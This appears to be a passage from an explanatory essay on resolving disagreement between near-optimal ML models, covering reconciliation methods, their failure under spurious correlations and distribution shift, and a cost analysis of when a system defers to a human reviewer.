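An engineer who has labelled data can use them to remove the disagreement. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) proposes a method that uses groups of people for whom two models give very different average probabilities. At most one of the averages can match the share of the group with a positive outcome, so at least one model is wrong, and labels for the group show by how much.

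Suppose two models disagree about 200 labelled people. Model A gives them an average probability of 0.8 and model B an average of 0.3, and 60 per cent of them are positive. Model B's average is 0.3 too low, so the method adds 0.3 to its predictions for this group. Adding the average gap d to every prediction lowers the model's mean squared error on the group by d², which is 0.09 here. The method repeats this for other groups until the two models rarely disagree. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that each update can only improve accuracy, and describes an extension that also makes the models agree on the best action to take for each person.

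Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, adapted the idea to a set of 25 near-optimal models of several kinds. They repeatedly pick the pairs of models that disagree most and correct the worse model of each pair by

z = λ × (average label − model's average) + (1 − λ) × (average of all 25 models − model's average)

All the averages are over the validation inputs on which the pair disagrees in the same direction. The constant λ sets how much the correction follows the labels rather than the other models. The researchers keep a correction only if it reduces the model's error on those validation inputs, and then apply it to every test input on which the same two models disagree in the same direction.

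On four datasets about income, reoffending, moving home and travel time, this made differences of more than 0.05 between pairs of models 90.5 to 99.8 per cent less frequent. Accuracy changed by −0.73 to +2.58 per cent compared with averaging the 25 models. The largest gain, on travel time, was no better than the gain from picking the model that did best on the validation data (+2.61 per cent).

Correcting the models can replace deferring if the labelled data come from the same source as the inputs the system will receive, and if a correct average for each group is good enough. The census and credit datasets in the deferral experiments probably meet the first condition. But an average may not be enough for a decision about one person. After the correction above, model B gives the 200 people an average of 0.6, and 40 per cent of them are negative. A human who knows more about each person could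 still do better.

Correction does not help when a spurious correlation is complete. The validation data then contain no round blue objects, so a model that uses shape and a model that uses colour never disagree on them, which leaves nothing to correct. Deferring is still useful because the two models will disagree on such objects later. Haghighat and colleagues also acknowledge that reconciling pairs of models does not address a bias that all the models share.

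Correction can even remove a useful warning when the data distribution shifts. In the faulty-instrument version of the two-cue example, colour always matches the label in the training and validation data, but the recorded shape sometimes does not. For red objects wrongly recorded as not round, the label is 1, the colour model predicts 1 and the shape model predicts 0. With λ = 1, the method raises the shape model's predictions to 1 wherever the models disagree in this way. If the new source contains red objects that really are not round, both models then predict 1 for them. Without the correction, the models would disagree, and a consensus rule would defer.

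Another step in the same paper carries a similar risk. Before reconciling the models, Haghighat and colleagues sometimes look for outliers, which are examples whose label contradicts a strong average prediction of the near-optimal models, and flip the labels of those in the training set. This helps when the label is wrong. But if every model uses colour, a single correctly labelled round blue object would also be treated as an outlier, and flipping its label would remove the only evidence against the shortcut.

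### The cost of questions and errors

How much a system should defer depends on how bad an error is compared with asking a human. Suppose it sees 1,000 objects. Shape and colour match in 900 of them, 50 are round but not red, and 50 are red but not round. The true label is the shape. An error adds 10 to the total loss, a question adds 1, and the human who answers is always right.

| System | Questions | Errors | Total cost |
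|---|---|---|---|
| An ensemble in which every model uses colour | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The colour rule and the "both" rule | 50 | 50 | 550 |
| An over-broad set that defers on 500 objects, including all the mismatched ones | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| The colour rule and the shape rule | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A human who labels everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The ensemble that shares the shortcut costs as much as having no automatic system. The pair that differs only on shape and colour costs a tenth as much. The pair with the "both" rule falls in between because both of its rules mislabel round objects that are not red.

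The ranking depends on how many objects break the shortcut. If none do, the colour ensemble costs nothing and the over-broad set still costs 500, assuming it asks as often as before. The over-broad set costs less only if more than 50 objects in 1,000 break the shortcut, and an engineer usually does not know in advance how many will.

Banerjee and colleagues assume, as the table does, that the reviewer labels every referred input correctly. If the reviewer is wrong one time in ten, each question has an expected cost of 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. The total is then 200 for the pair that differs only on shape and colour, and 1,000 for the over-broad set, which loses its whole advantage over the colour ensemble.

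The same penalties apply to the choice of trigger. Suppose that 15 of 20 networks use colour and five use shape, and that each network makes an independent mistake on 1 per cent of the 900 matching objects. At least one network will disagree with the rest on about 18 per cent of those objects, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18. A system that requires unanimity would ask about 164 unnecessary questions and 100 useful ones, for a total penalty of about 264. The voting test that Black and colleagues use would avoid nearly all of the unnecessary questions, but it would answer all 100 mismatched objects wrongly, for a penalty of about 1,000. If all 20 networks used colour, requiring unanimity would bring a penalty of about 1,164, more than never deferring.
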